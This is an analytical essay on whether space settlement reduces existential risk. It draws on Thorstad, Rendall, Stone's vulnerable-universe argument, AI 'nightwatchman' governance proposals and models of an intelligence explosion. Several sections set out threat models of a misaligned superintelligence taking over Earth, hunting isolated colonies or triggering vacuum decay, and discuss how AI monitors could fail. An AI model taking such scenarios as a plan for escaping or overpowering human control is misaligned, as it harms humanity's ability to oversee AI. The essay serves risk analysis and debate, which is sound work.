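The philosopher David Thorstad questions how much safety settlement could bring even without AI. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he challenges a common argument that reducing existential risk is enormously valuable because the risk is high and the future could be vast. He extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski and finds that high estimates of risk tend to weaken this argument.

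If humanity faces a 20 percent risk of extinction in every century, it will survive another four centuries on average. Removing this century's risk entirely would raise the average only to five, because the risk in later centuries would be as high as ever. But suppose the risk falls to 0.1 percent per century once this century is over. The average is then 800 centuries, and removing this century's risk raises it to 1,000. The belief that risk is high now but will soon become very low is called the time of perils hypothesis. Anyone who thinks the risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value seems to need to assume something like this hypothesis.

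Some people expect the risk of extinction to fall once humans settle space, but Thorstad doubts that it would fall soon enough or far enough. In an online discussion of the paper, he pointed out that to reach even a few dozen planets within 2,000 years, people would have to travel several light-years with enough settlers and supplies to make each colony viable. He accepted that settlements might help a great deal with disasters short of extinction.

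Rendall notes that the journal version of the argument explicitly sets AI aside. This is a large omission, though it is not obvious whether including AI would strengthen or weaken the argument. Misaligned AI would add to the risk that settlement cannot remove. With a correlated risk of 5 percent per century, humanity would survive about 19 more centuries on average, far short of 1,000, however many settlements it had. But Gottlieb suggests that well-aligned AI might protect people against other dangers, which could end the time of perils without any settlement.

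### Colonies that cut themselves off

Rendall, a critic of Thorstad, agrees that many settlements, perhaps most, would remain vulnerable, but he questions whether all of them would. A misaligned AI can travel between planets as a signal, but somebody has to receive the signal and run what it contains. He expects some groups to leave Earth for religious, moral or aesthetic reasons, or specifically to preserve humanity, and many of these to refuse contact with other planets. He therefore thinks Ord's estimate of the correlation is too high.

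He admits some people would evade such a ban. The totalitarian states of the twentieth century never managed to stop everyone from listening to foreign radio, and a superintelligence might be very good at tricking people into listening. But some colonies might use their own superintelligent systems to block communication, and others might give up modern technology or lose it in a disaster. Only a few colonies would have to survive for humanity to have a long future.

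Humanity could probably survive an AI that destroyed Earth if there were enough colonies, even if each colony would probably be destroyed too. Suppose each of ten colonies has a 10 percent chance of escaping the AI. If those chances are independent, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one colony escapes. With fifty colonies, the chance is over 99 percent.

This argument is weak because it assumes that the colonies' risks are independent, when all the colonies would face the same AI. If there is a 50% chance that the AI is both able and disposed to hunt down every colony, then the chance that anyone survives is at most 50%, however many colonies there are.

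In the comments on Rendall's essay, a reader writing as titotal asked why an AI that wanted people dead would need a receiver at all, when it could send an automated killer probe more easily than people could send a colony. Rendall replied that even ten settlements within the solar system would probably include a few that broke off contact, and that an AI would need strange motives to pursue them. It would also have to attack across a huge distance, which should favour the defenders if they could see the probe coming. Titotal countered that the solar system is not that large, since a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, and that colonies on other planets would be easier to destroy because those planets are much less habitable than Earth.

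Titotal's argument is more convincing within the solar system. Defenders may well have an advantage against a roughly equal attacker, but an AI that had beaten everyone on Earth would probably control Earth's industry, while the colony would have only its own. Ten years is also a long time for an AI that can improve itself. Rendall's argument is stronger for other stars, where the distances are thousands of times greater. Even there, the fast probes that Armstrong and Sandberg designed for settling galaxies could carry an attacker instead.

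Another commenter, Kai Williams, pointed out that living on another planet probably requires technology at least as good as today's, and that colonies may depend on Earth's factories for a long time. This is a serious problem for the idea of a low-technology refuge, because people could not live in Neolithic conditions anywhere in the solar system except Earth, the only place with breathable air. Rendall concedes that a colony that gave up its instruments also could not see a probe coming.

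A fragile colony also gives less protection against ordinary dangers. If Earth has a 10 percent chance of destruction per century and a struggling colony has a 50 percent chance, the chance that separate causes destroy both is 5 percent, compared with 1 percent if the colony were as safe as Earth. The colony halves the risk from those causes, which is useful but much less than the tenfold reduction in the table.

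The commenter Arepo argued that even a colony dependent on Earth could be useful, because it would only have to outlast a nuclear winter or pandemic there and then send people back once conditions improved. That seems right for temporary disasters. After an AI takeover, though, the colonists might have no safe Earth to return to, so they would need to be able to live without it indefinitely.

### What would make the risk less correlated

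How strongly AI risk off Earth is correlated with AI risk on Earth depends partly on how people build the settlements. Existing plans would make the correlation strong. Zimmerman reports that Musk intends to send robots ahead to build the infrastructure and has applied to launch 100,000 satellites that would supply computing power to AI devices on Earth and the Moon. Jim Cantrell, a member of SpaceX's founding team, explained that it makes little sense to put a highly capable AI in every robot when the satellites can do the computing centrally. This is probably the cheapest way to run a Moon base, but whoever or whatever controls the satellites would also control the robots that built the settlement and may still maintain it.

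Cutting the data link would help, but colonists would lose medical advice, new designs and contact with their families. They would also have to stop listening before anything went wrong, since a superintelligence could make its first message look like an ordinary one from Earth and nobody on Mars could go and check. The signal delay of up to 22 minutes would not protect them, because a harmful program would still work when it arrived. A colony could transmit without receiving, but then it would hear no warnings. It would also lose one of the benefits that Garrett expects from having several planets, which is that people on one planet can learn from a disaster on another.

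Isolation would not protect a colony from flaws in the AI it brings with it. A flaw in an AI system's goals might show only after years of use, or only once the system has enough power to act on them. A colony using the same system as Earth could then suffer the same failure, even if it had broken off contact on the day it landed. To avoid this, the colonists would need AI developed by a different method, or no advanced AI at all. A colony of a million people would find it hard to develop its own, and the attempt would create one more place where AI could go wrong.

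A settlement would also find it difficult to do without AI, and in this respect it could be more exposed than Earth is. If every AI system on Earth stopped working, the economic damage would be severe, but people could still breathe. In a sealed settlement, machines have to supply the air, remove the carbon dioxide and keep the temperature bearable. A misaligned system in charge of those machines could kill everyone by switching them off. The builders could reduce this danger by controlling the air and water with simple software that people can inspect and override. The settlement would also need spare parts and enough people trained to fit them, and a small colony that relied on robots for most of its labour might have neither.

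A settlement's builders have some control over its links, software and life support, but not over the goals of an AI that takes over Earth. Rendall thinks the AI would need peculiar goals to pursue a few isolated settlers across the solar system. Titotal answered with the example of the Sentinelese, who live in isolation on an island in the Indian Ocean. An AI might kill them because it wants all matter for computing, like the machine in Bostrom's example, but that reason applies equally to a colony on Pluto. An AI with no reason to kill the Sentinelese might spare the colony too, but then people would also survive on Earth, and the colony would not have been needed to prevent extinction.

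A distant colony therefore makes the difference between survival and extinction only if the AI kills everybody on Earth and then leaves the colony alone. It might do so if, for instance, it killed people because they could switch it off, and saw no threat in a small, silent settlement billions of kilometres away. But it might also decide that the colonists could one day build a rival AI, and that destroying them early would take little effort. Neither Rendall nor his critics estimate the probability of these cases, although the value of a colony as protection from superintelligent AI depends almost entirely on how likely they are.

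## Whether more settlements mean more sources of catastrophe

The refuge calculation kept the correlated risk at 5 percent per century regardless of the number of settlements. That is reasonable for a danger that starts on Earth and spreads outwards. But if such a disaster could start in any settlement, each new settlement would add to the risk they all share. Jordan Stone (2025) argued in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that this added risk would eventually outweigh the safety that settlements provide.

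Stone starts from the claim that some catastrophes would spread without limit, so no civilisation could be large enough to survive them. A settled galaxy would contain many star systems that govern themselves, because messages between them take years and their cultures would drift apart. Any of them could start a galaxy-wide catastrophe, by accident or on purpose. Stone thinks the likeliest motive would be a wish to end suffering on an astronomical scale. But he says the motive hardly matters, because as long as each system has some chance of starting a catastrophe, the chance that at least one will do so grows with the number of systems and over time until it is effectively 100 percent.

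### How small chances add up

Suppose that each of *n* star systems independently has a probability *q* of starting a galaxy-wide catastrophe in a given century. The chance that none does is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The table uses a *q* of 0.1 percent.

| Independent star systems | Chance of a galaxy-wide catastrophe in one century |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
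| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

Extra centuries have the same effect as extra systems. Ten systems would reach 63 percent after a hundred centuries.

In a comment on Stone's essay, Ord combined this effect with the benefit of having backups. In his example, each planet has a 10 percent chance per century of destroying itself and a one in a million chance of destroying every planet, and survivors can resettle the planets that fail. The risk of losing everything in a century is about 10 percent with one planet and 1 percent with two, and it is lowest with six, at about seven in a million. Beyond six, each added planet increases the risk. A thousand planets are about as risky as three, and with a million the risk is 63 percent. Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily, but if each planet has any fixed chance of destroying all the others, the risk will eventually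 rise as planets are added.

Ord had long expected humanity to adopt a common constitution that banned settlements from attacking one another. He had not noticed that the risk of accidents would still grow with the number of settlements, even if all of them obeyed it. Keeping the total risk to 1 percent per century across a galaxy of 100 billion settled systems would require each system's risk to be about one in ten trillion per century. Ord doubts that risk grows with population in the same way, because a well-governed system need not be as dangerous as its most reckless citizen.

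The formula also applies to rival AI laboratories on one planet, so a larger *n* changes only the scale of the risk. Distance changes its nature, because no inspector could reach a laboratory a thousand light-years away in time to prevent a catastrophe.

Stone's conclusion that a galaxy-wide catastrophe is nearly certain also depends on *q*, the risk per system, not falling too quickly. If a thousand systems started at 0.1 percent each and halved their risk every century, they would have about a 14 percent chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. Ten such systems would have a 98 percent chance. If *q* stayed constant, the chance would be zero in both cases. Halving the risk every century would take extraordinary discipline, and the risk per system would have to fall even faster if the number of systems kept growing.

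The assumption that the risks are independent is harder to defend. Another commenter, Michael St Jules, compared the situation to a coin that might be fair or might have heads on both sides. If it has two heads, no number of tosses will produce tails. Similarly, if there is a 70 percent chance that no catastrophe can destroy a whole galaxy, the total risk cannot exceed 30 percent, however many systems there are. Stone replied that a galactic civilisation needs the two-headed coin and could not distinguish it from one that lands heads 99.9999999 percent of the time. His reply is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't restore the near-certainty of catastrophe. He later explained that "probably" in his title meant just over 50 percent.

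### How far each threat would spread

Stone sorts threats by their reach. Volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts, nuclear war and failed attempts to engineer the climate would ruin only one planet. Exploding stars, wandering black holes and accidents with giant structures could destroy a civilisation in one or a few star systems, but one spread across the galaxy would survive them.

He lists ten threats that might have no such limit. For each, he guesses the probability that it could happen at all in the long-term future, and the probability that it would end a galactic civilisation if somebody or something set it off.

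| Threat | Possible at all | Would end a galactic civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter, which might convert ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% |
| Changes to the constants of physics | 10% | 100% |
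| Interactions with other universes | 10% | 100% |
| Collapse of society or loss of its values | 10% | 100% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% |

Stone says these probabilities are his own judgements. He gave speculative physics a default of 10 percent and remarked that a conservative figure would be nearer 1 percent. Four of the physical threats have the default value. If they are independent, the chance that at least one of them is possible is 34 percent, but it would be 4 percent if each had a value of 1 percent.

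The commenter Sharmake objected that galaxy-scale threats either allow some defence or depend on shaky premises about physics. Sharmake thought a civilisation with even one Dyson swarm would be almost impossible to destroy unless our understanding of physics is badly wrong, so Stone had identified a tail risk rather than a probable doom. Stone answered that he could probably disregard each threat alone, but that after considering the whole list he believed one or two were real. He also suspects that he has named fewer than half of them, since an ancient Roman could hardly have foreseen the dangers of AI. That is fair, but unknown physics could equally well make new defences possible.

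### Vacuum decay

Vacuum decay fits Stone's first premise best, because no defence against it seems possible. Physicists describe empty space as the lowest-energy state of the fields that fill it. Our vacuum may be metastable, meaning that it is only a local minimum, like a hollow partway down a hillside, with a lower-energy state on the far side of an energy barrier. If a small region crossed the barrier, it would form a bubble of the lower-energy state. A very small bubble would collapse, because its surface would take more energy to form than its interior released. A bubble above a critical size would grow at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Light from the bubble would arrive barely ahead of it, so there would be no useful warning.

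*The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 105 specialists, 20 of whom responded. On average, the respondents gave a 45.6 percent chance that our vacuum is metastable. They also estimated the chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger its decay if it is metastable. The published average is 18.8 percent, which seems too low, since five respondents answered 90 percent or more, which alone would bring the average to at least 22.5 percent. Either way, the average is not very informative because the respondents were so divided, with eleven of the twenty answering zero.

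Some who answered zero argued that if anything could trigger decay, the hot early universe or 13.7 billion years of natural collisions would already have done so. Those at the other extreme argued that a sufficiently advanced civilisation can do whatever the laws of physics allow. Stone found the second argument convincing, so his table gives vacuum decay 50 percent. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, replied that physicists can describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could make one because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms.

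*Destroying the universe* examines what it would take to do so deliberately. The best-understood route involves the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass. It would need less than a kilojoule of energy, but a great many Higgs particles would have to converge as a single, precisely shaped spherical wave, and no known method comes close to producing one. The universe has survived natural collisions between pairs of particles at enormous energies, but this is almost no evidence that such a many-particle collision would be safe, because none has ever occurred in nature.

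Microscopic black holes might also trigger vacuum decay, though physicists disagree about this. Producing one might require particle collisions at the Planck energy, where gravity becomes important for individual particles. To reach that energy with existing methods, an accelerator would have to be almost as long as the radius of the Milky Way. According to Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe*, collisions at this energy could trigger decay, but *Destroying the universe* suggests that a collision of only a few particles usually would not. It puts the overall chance that an advanced civilisation could cause vacuum decay at about 25 percent, and considers success very unlikely with the resources of one solar system.

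If that is right, *n* should count only civilisations able to build such equipment. A million settlements that each controlled one star might add nothing to the risk of vacuum decay, while a few that controlled whole galaxies might add a great deal.

### A hostile machine from one star system

Self-replicating machines need no new physics. Stone borrows an example from the writer Charlie Stross, in which a single malicious civilisation releases a self-replicating probe that fires lasers at every planet with signs of technology. Finnveden pointed out that the probe in this example kills civilisations before they become powerful. An advanced civilisation could probably watch for hostile probes and destroy them before they had built enough weapons to threaten it.

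A hostile superintelligence could design better probes. Stone thinks that building a new superintelligence may always be an existential risk, even if people elsewhere solved misalignment long before. Knowing how to build a safe system does not ensure that every later builder will do so. A safe superintelligence that arrived first might prevent anyone on its own planet from building a dangerous one, but a dangerous system elsewhere in the galaxy could have centuries to grow before the safe one detected it.

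Whether a threat from one settlement could destroy everyone depends on whether attack is easier than defence. Stone initially thought attack would be easier, because the power to destroy has always exceeded the power to protect and build. A country takes centuries to create, for example, but nuclear weapons could destroy it within an hour. Finnveden thought defence was more likely to win, and Stone now thinks basic physics favours the defender.

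That change weakens his case about AI considerably. If star systems can defend themselves, a misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone in the system where it arose but get no farther, and having many settlements would protect humanity after all. To threaten the whole galaxy, the AI would need something no defence can stop. Vacuum decay is the obvious candidate, especially for an AI that places no value on its own survival. The danger from distant AI therefore depends heavily on the same unsettled physics.

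### Whether AI would already be keeping watch

Several of Stone's critics accept that settling thousands of star systems without supervision would be dangerous but doubt that it will ever happen. Finnveden expects interstellar settlement to be so slow and difficult that very capable AI will come first. If people can align that AI, he thinks there will be plenty of time to find solutions. Forecasts support this order of events. Stone cites a median forecast of 2248 for the first interstellar mission, from the prediction site Metaculus. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2040, after governments delay it by ten years.

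Stone replies that the important date is when the first mission able to spread by itself departs, since a whole galactic civilisation might follow from it. He thinks such a mission could still leave before aligned superintelligence exists. He admits that faster ships would probably overtake it, but says the settlers might reject the government those ships brought and be able to defend themselves. The critics have the stronger argument if the AI is aligned, but if it isn't, humanity may lose control on Earth before any ship leaves.

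A commenter writing as Buck suggested a simpler solution, which is to send AI monitors with the settlers to enforce the law. Stone had already listed what a government would need to prevent galaxy-wide catastrophes. It would have to:

- spread ahead of settlers, or at least with them
- be impossible to overthrow, manipulate or avoid
- know every route to a galaxy-wide catastrophe or to astronomical suffering
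- observe any activity that might lead to one
- have the power to stop it
- detect emerging alien civilisations and either absorb them or work with them.

He observed that the items about knowledge and power come close to describing God, and concluded that the job might require a superintelligence.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops a proposal from the AI Futures Project's work on space governance, in which every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI that enforced a short universal code. The code would include bans on destroying the universe and on creating astronomical suffering. The AI is called a nightwatchman after the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which does little more than protect people and their property. Each nightwatchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage within its colony, check how people used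 computing power, and stop any probe from leaving without a copy of itself. If someone discovered a new way to destroy the universe, every nightwatchman would receive a message to look for it.

This would lower *q*, but it would also make the star systems' risks less independent. If all the nightwatchmen shared a design, one flaw could affect every settled system at once, and the flawed machines would already hold power there. Different designs would avoid this, but then a single bad one could allow its system to destroy the rest. If each of ten independent designs had a 1 percent chance of such a flaw, the chance that at least one was flawed would be almost 10 percent, by the same formula as before.

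Forethought acknowledges this trade-off, along with the dangers of constant surveillance and of making a bad code permanent. It would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the machines would enforce only the narrow code, and no existing alignment method can provide them. This would change the nature of AI risk, because preventing catastrophe would require people to give AI systems permanent power over every settlement, which is close to what they fear from a takeover.

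Jacob Watts, another commenter, proposed a weaker system that would only watch for dangerous projects, alert others to them and delete its records of everything else. Stone liked that it was less intrusive but doubted that help could arrive in time. Neighbours would probably have thousands of years to respond to the building of a galaxy-sized accelerator, but they might have no time to respond to a small device that could be built quickly.

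### Outrunning the disaster

Jelle Donders suggested that expansion into space might eventually bring safety, because probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light would separate at almost twice that speed, so no single disaster could catch them all. Dan Keys corrected the physics, noting that two probes leaving Earth in opposite directions at 70 percent of the speed of light move at about 94 percent of it relative to each other. A signal from one can still reach the other. Only the expansion of the universe would eventually cut them off, perhaps after 20 billion years.

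Over shorter distances, a head start delays destruction but does not prevent it. Suppose a probe leaves Earth at 80 percent of the speed of light, and a vacuum bubble starts at Earth a million years later. If we ignore the expansion of space, the bubble catches the probe after another four million years, or after 99 million years if the probe travels at 99 percent of the speed of light. Donders accepted the correction and described the survivors as a thin shell of settlements around a growing region of destruction.

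*Destroying the universe* includes a model of this race across the expanding universe. If settlers travel at the speed of light, a bubble that starts behind them never catches up, so some galaxies at the frontier survive even with many bubbles. Slower settlers can also escape if each galaxy takes long enough to trigger decay, because a bubble that starts later covers less distance before the expansion of space carries the remaining galaxies out of reach. Below a certain speed, however, almost everything they settled is lost. Fast expansion might therefore prevent total extinction without saving most of the settled universe.

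### Disasters that aliens might start

If other civilisations exist, people do not control all of the actors that *n* counts. Stone considers aliens more dangerous than superintelligence, partly because they could build a superintelligence themselves. However well people aligned their own AI systems, they would not make a hostile alien AI any safer. Staying on Earth would not help either, since a vacuum bubble would destroy the planet whether or not anyone had left it.

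Joseph Chu objected that other civilisations could have had a head start of billions of years, so our survival suggests that they are absent or harmless, or that Stone has exaggerated the threats. Stone answered that people could only find themselves where no such disaster had reached, which makes their survival weak evidence. That answer works for vacuum decay, but a slow fleet of hostile machines might be visible long before it arrived, so an empty sky is some evidence against such fleets. Chu added that light takes time to cross space, so a disaster that has already begun far away may not have reached us yet.

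Aliens also complicate the advice against expanding into space. *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, Stone's 2026 follow-up, warns that a small, cautious civilisation might have no influence over how others manage these dangers. If so, expansion would increase the number of human actors able to cause a catastrophe, but it would also give humanity more power to restrain alien ones.

### The case for delaying interstellar missions

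Stone wants a ban on interstellar travel until people understand galaxy-wide threats and know how to guard against them through governance. He argues that humanity is in an unusually strong position while it occupies one solar system, because it can still decide what every later settlement will be able to do. At the rate Ord estimates galaxies become unreachable, waiting a thousand years would lose only about one in five million of them. Forethought similarly suggests waiting until close to technological maturity, when the designers of the nightwatchmen would know better what to prevent.

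The delay itself would sacrifice little, but enforcing it might be difficult. If Armstrong and Sandberg are right that small groups will be able to afford a launch, any one of them could break the ban. The formula therefore also applies to the ban, with *n* as the number of groups in the solar system that are able to launch. Donders doubted that waiting would remain wise once fast probes existed, since the first to leave would have the best chance of outrunning a disaster.

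Stone's follow-up calls his argument the "Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis", a name the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave it. Stone puts the chance that such threats are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at between 20 and 70 percent, depending on the day. He reasons that catastrophe becomes inevitable only if the actors in space are powerful, numerous and different from one another, so changing any one of these conditions would reduce the danger. An enforcer could limit how many stars each civilisation controlled. Robots could collect energy from other systems without founding independent societies there, or people could live in virtual worlds and be unable to affect anything outside them.

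*What to do in a vulnerable universe* also considers making every settlement alike, for instance by sending the same AI to all of them. They would then all do roughly the same thing, and the chance that any of them started a catastrophe would be close to either zero or 100 percent. Stone does not choose between these plans. He expects a future superintelligence to replace any plan people make now, and thinks work on AI alignment is the most practical response for now.

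## What self-improving AI does to the speed and order of expansion

Stone's critics expect very capable AI to arrive long before anyone settles another star. Whether they are right depends on how quickly AI improves once AI systems do the research, and on how much that research speeds up other technology, including rockets and factories.

### A loop that speeds up or dies away

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a feedback loop that could run entirely in software. AI systems find better algorithms, which make the next AI systems more capable on the same chips, and those systems find better algorithms still. The loop might not last, because most inventions raise researchers' productivity only once. The first automated researchers might double their successors' performance, the next generation might achieve only a 50 percent improvement, and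 progress would soon slow again.

For rapid progress to continue, each doubling of research effort has to produce at least one doubling of software performance. To see why in a simple model, let *r* be the number of times performance doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. The model assumes that AI systems do all the research and that the effort they supply each month is proportional to their performance. Each doubling of performance then takes 2 to the power (1 − *r*)/*r* times as long as the one before, so doublings get faster if *r* is above 1 and slower if it is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

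| Value of *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

With *r* at 2, the model fits an unlimited number of doublings into about 41 months. That is impossible, so some limit outside the model would have to end the explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this limit may be far off, because by one measure language models need roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood. They cite estimates from several kinds of software in which doubling the effort generally more than doubled performance, and they put the chance of an accelerating loop at about even.

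### A century of progress in ten years

The loop concerns only AI, but MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that AI could drive as much technological progress in less than a decade as a century would bring at the recent rate. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. In 2025 they estimated that the research effort AI could supply was growing about 25-fold a year, because the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability was falling tenfold each year while the computing power available for running models grew 2.5 times. Once AI contributes as much to research as people do, a point they call parity, most of the growth in total research effort would come from AI.

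They then asked how much research effort it would take to make a century of progress in a decade. Ten times the effort would not be enough, because the easiest discoveries come first and researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. With both effects in the model, total effort has to grow about 600-fold over the decade. They raised this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

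| | Growth in research effort over ten years | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers alone | 1.5 times | 1.04 times |
| Needed for a century in a decade | 600 times | 1.9 times |
| Needed if experiments and equipment slow progress | 10,000 times | 2.5 times |
| AI after parity, without the software loop | 10 million times | 5 times |
| AI after parity, with the software loop | 100 trillion times | 25 times |

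The fourth row is their conservative case, in which training runs have stopped growing, other improvements have slowed by about 30 percent, and AI systems do not set off a software loop. The total is still a thousand times what they think a century of progress in a decade requires. (They elsewhere put this case at ten billion, but fivefold annual growth gives about ten million.) The prediction of very fast technological change therefore depends on parity, which MacAskill and Moorhouse thought likely within two decades, but not on self-improvement. Self-improvement mainly affects how soon parity comes and how far AI goes beyond it.

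The allowance for experiments is the weakest number in the argument, because it is only an assumption that a further tenfold increase in thinking would make up for the delays. The defense offered is that overall progress depends on the average field rather than the slowest one, and that AI researchers with time to spare could design each experiment extremely well.

The last step is from technology to industry. Today, a factory owner who buys more machines eventually runs short of people to work them. If AI took over the guidance and robots the manual work, factories could build more factories, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could double every few years or even every few months. This is a second feedback loop, in physical production, and it doesn't depend on the one in software.

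An industrial explosion would also reach physical limits on Earth. People now use energy equal to about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches the planet. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fusion plants producing half as much power as that sunlight would warm Earth by tens of degrees. That is 5,000 times present energy use, so an industry that doubled its use of fusion power every year would get there in about twelve years, and would have a strong reason to move into space well before then. Solar farms in space could supply over 100 billion times as much energy as people use today. An industrial explosion would therefore probably lead to expansion into space even if nobody wanted to live there, and it would supply the automated mining and construction that Armstrong and Sandberg assume in their plan for Mercury.

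### Thorstad's objections and the evidence from 2026

Thorstad, who criticizes the time of perils hypothesis, also rejects the singularity hypothesis, which holds that self-improving AI would quickly become far more intelligent than people. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that the slowest step in a process limits the rest, and that hardware eventually reaches physical limits. He adds that enormous increases in computing power have produced much smaller increases in ability. He thinks such a strong claim about growth needs much better evidence than its defenders have given.

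MacAskill and Moorhouse's model already accounts for the first objection, which is one reason why a tenfold speed-up needs 600 times the effort. The second is harder to answer. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, if AI makes a share *p* of the work go *s* times as fast, the whole job goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Even if AI did 90 percent of the work instantly, the whole job would go only ten times as fast. Kwa, a researcher at the independent evaluator METR, makes the similar point that faster coding can raise output only up to a fixed limit if other work is a strict bottleneck.

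Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast for overall progress to double. As Thorstad would expect, much of the speedup in writing code does not carry over to producing better models.

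There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up AI development. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes findings from METR, which spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with 80 percent of the acceleration. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

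The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the finding that bears most directly on Thorstad's objection. Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of 90 percent to April 2024, and links it to the rise of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning.

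Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, introduced another measure, an index of how far AI had automated the company's research and development. Claude led about 26 percent of that work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that "led" means the AI did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. None of the work reached full autonomy, but Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent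 of it.

Claude graded Anthropic's own use of Claude, so the exact figure deserves some caution. A rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is too large to be only a grading error, but it measures Claude's share of the work, not the speed of the results. The remaining human share may also be the hardest to automate. To test this, Anthropic asked models to propose the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A Claude judge preferred the proposal from Anthropic's best model to the human's choice 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

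The 2026 evidence counts against the view that bottlenecks would stop AI from speeding up AI research at all. It does not yet show whether *r* is above 1, because that would require observing several doublings and separating the effect of software from that of extra chips. The evidence also comes almost entirely from work on computers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill accepted that fields with slow experiments would lag behind mathematics and computer science. For example, an ideal trial of how diet affects lifespan would take 70 years, however clever its designers. Space travel has similar delays. A better engine might shorten the flight to Mars, but no engine could carry a probe to another star faster than light. MacAskill also said that superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, do not share many of his views.

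### Whether AI or settlement comes first

Forecasts put the automation of AI research well before interstellar travel. The median Metaculus forecast for a first interstellar mission, as Stone cited it, is 2248. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and found that AI could plausibly be doing nearly all of the company's research by the end of 2027. That trend is based on only a few months of data and could easily change, but AI would still come first even if the extrapolation were off by a century.

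Fast AI progress would probably bring the interstellar mission forward too. If technology advanced at ten times its usual rate from 2030, the 218 years of ordinary progress between then and 2248 would take about 22 years, and the mission could leave in the early 2050s. It might leave later than that, because the forecasters may already have allowed for some acceleration from AI and test flights would take time. Even with an early departure, settlers would not get ahead of AI, because AI would have caused the acceleration.

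The order is less certain within the solar system. Musk hopes to have a city on the Moon in about ten years, and a base there might well precede superintelligence. A settlement that needs nothing from Earth is much further off, since Cannon and Britt estimated that food production alone would take at least a century on Mars. People would be living independently on other planets when powerful AI arrives only if AI progress stalled for several generations or governments held it back for that long. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely but says that shortages of chips or energy, or a lasting lack of good research judgement in AI, could cause one.

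If settlement did come first, people and working institutions would already exist beyond Earth when the first dangerous AI appeared. They might have time to prepare, although they might also build dangerous AI themselves. If AI comes first, AI systems will probably design the ships, choose the sites and do most of the building. People could still make the final decisions, but they would rely on AI advice about machines they didn't fully understand. MacAskill and Moorhouse count races to seize resources in space among the challenges an intelligence explosion would bring, and recommend starting work on space property law before it happens.

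Distance also matters more if self-improving AI arrives before expansion into space. If technology progressed at ten times the usual rate, about 22 years' worth of change would happen between one good launch date for Mars and the next, and 85 years' worth while someone near Proxima Centauri waited for a reply from Earth. The best equipment available to inspectors when they left for Mars could be years out of date when they arrived.

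### Whether a faster risk is a different risk

Even so, self-improvement may only make AI risk arrive sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that if every process in history ran ten times as fast, the same events would follow in the same order. Some AI safety research is speeding up too. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97 percent of it in 800 hours of combined work. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

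But people do not speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to living through the last century's inventions while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed the American government would have taken a much riskier course if it had had to decide within a day.

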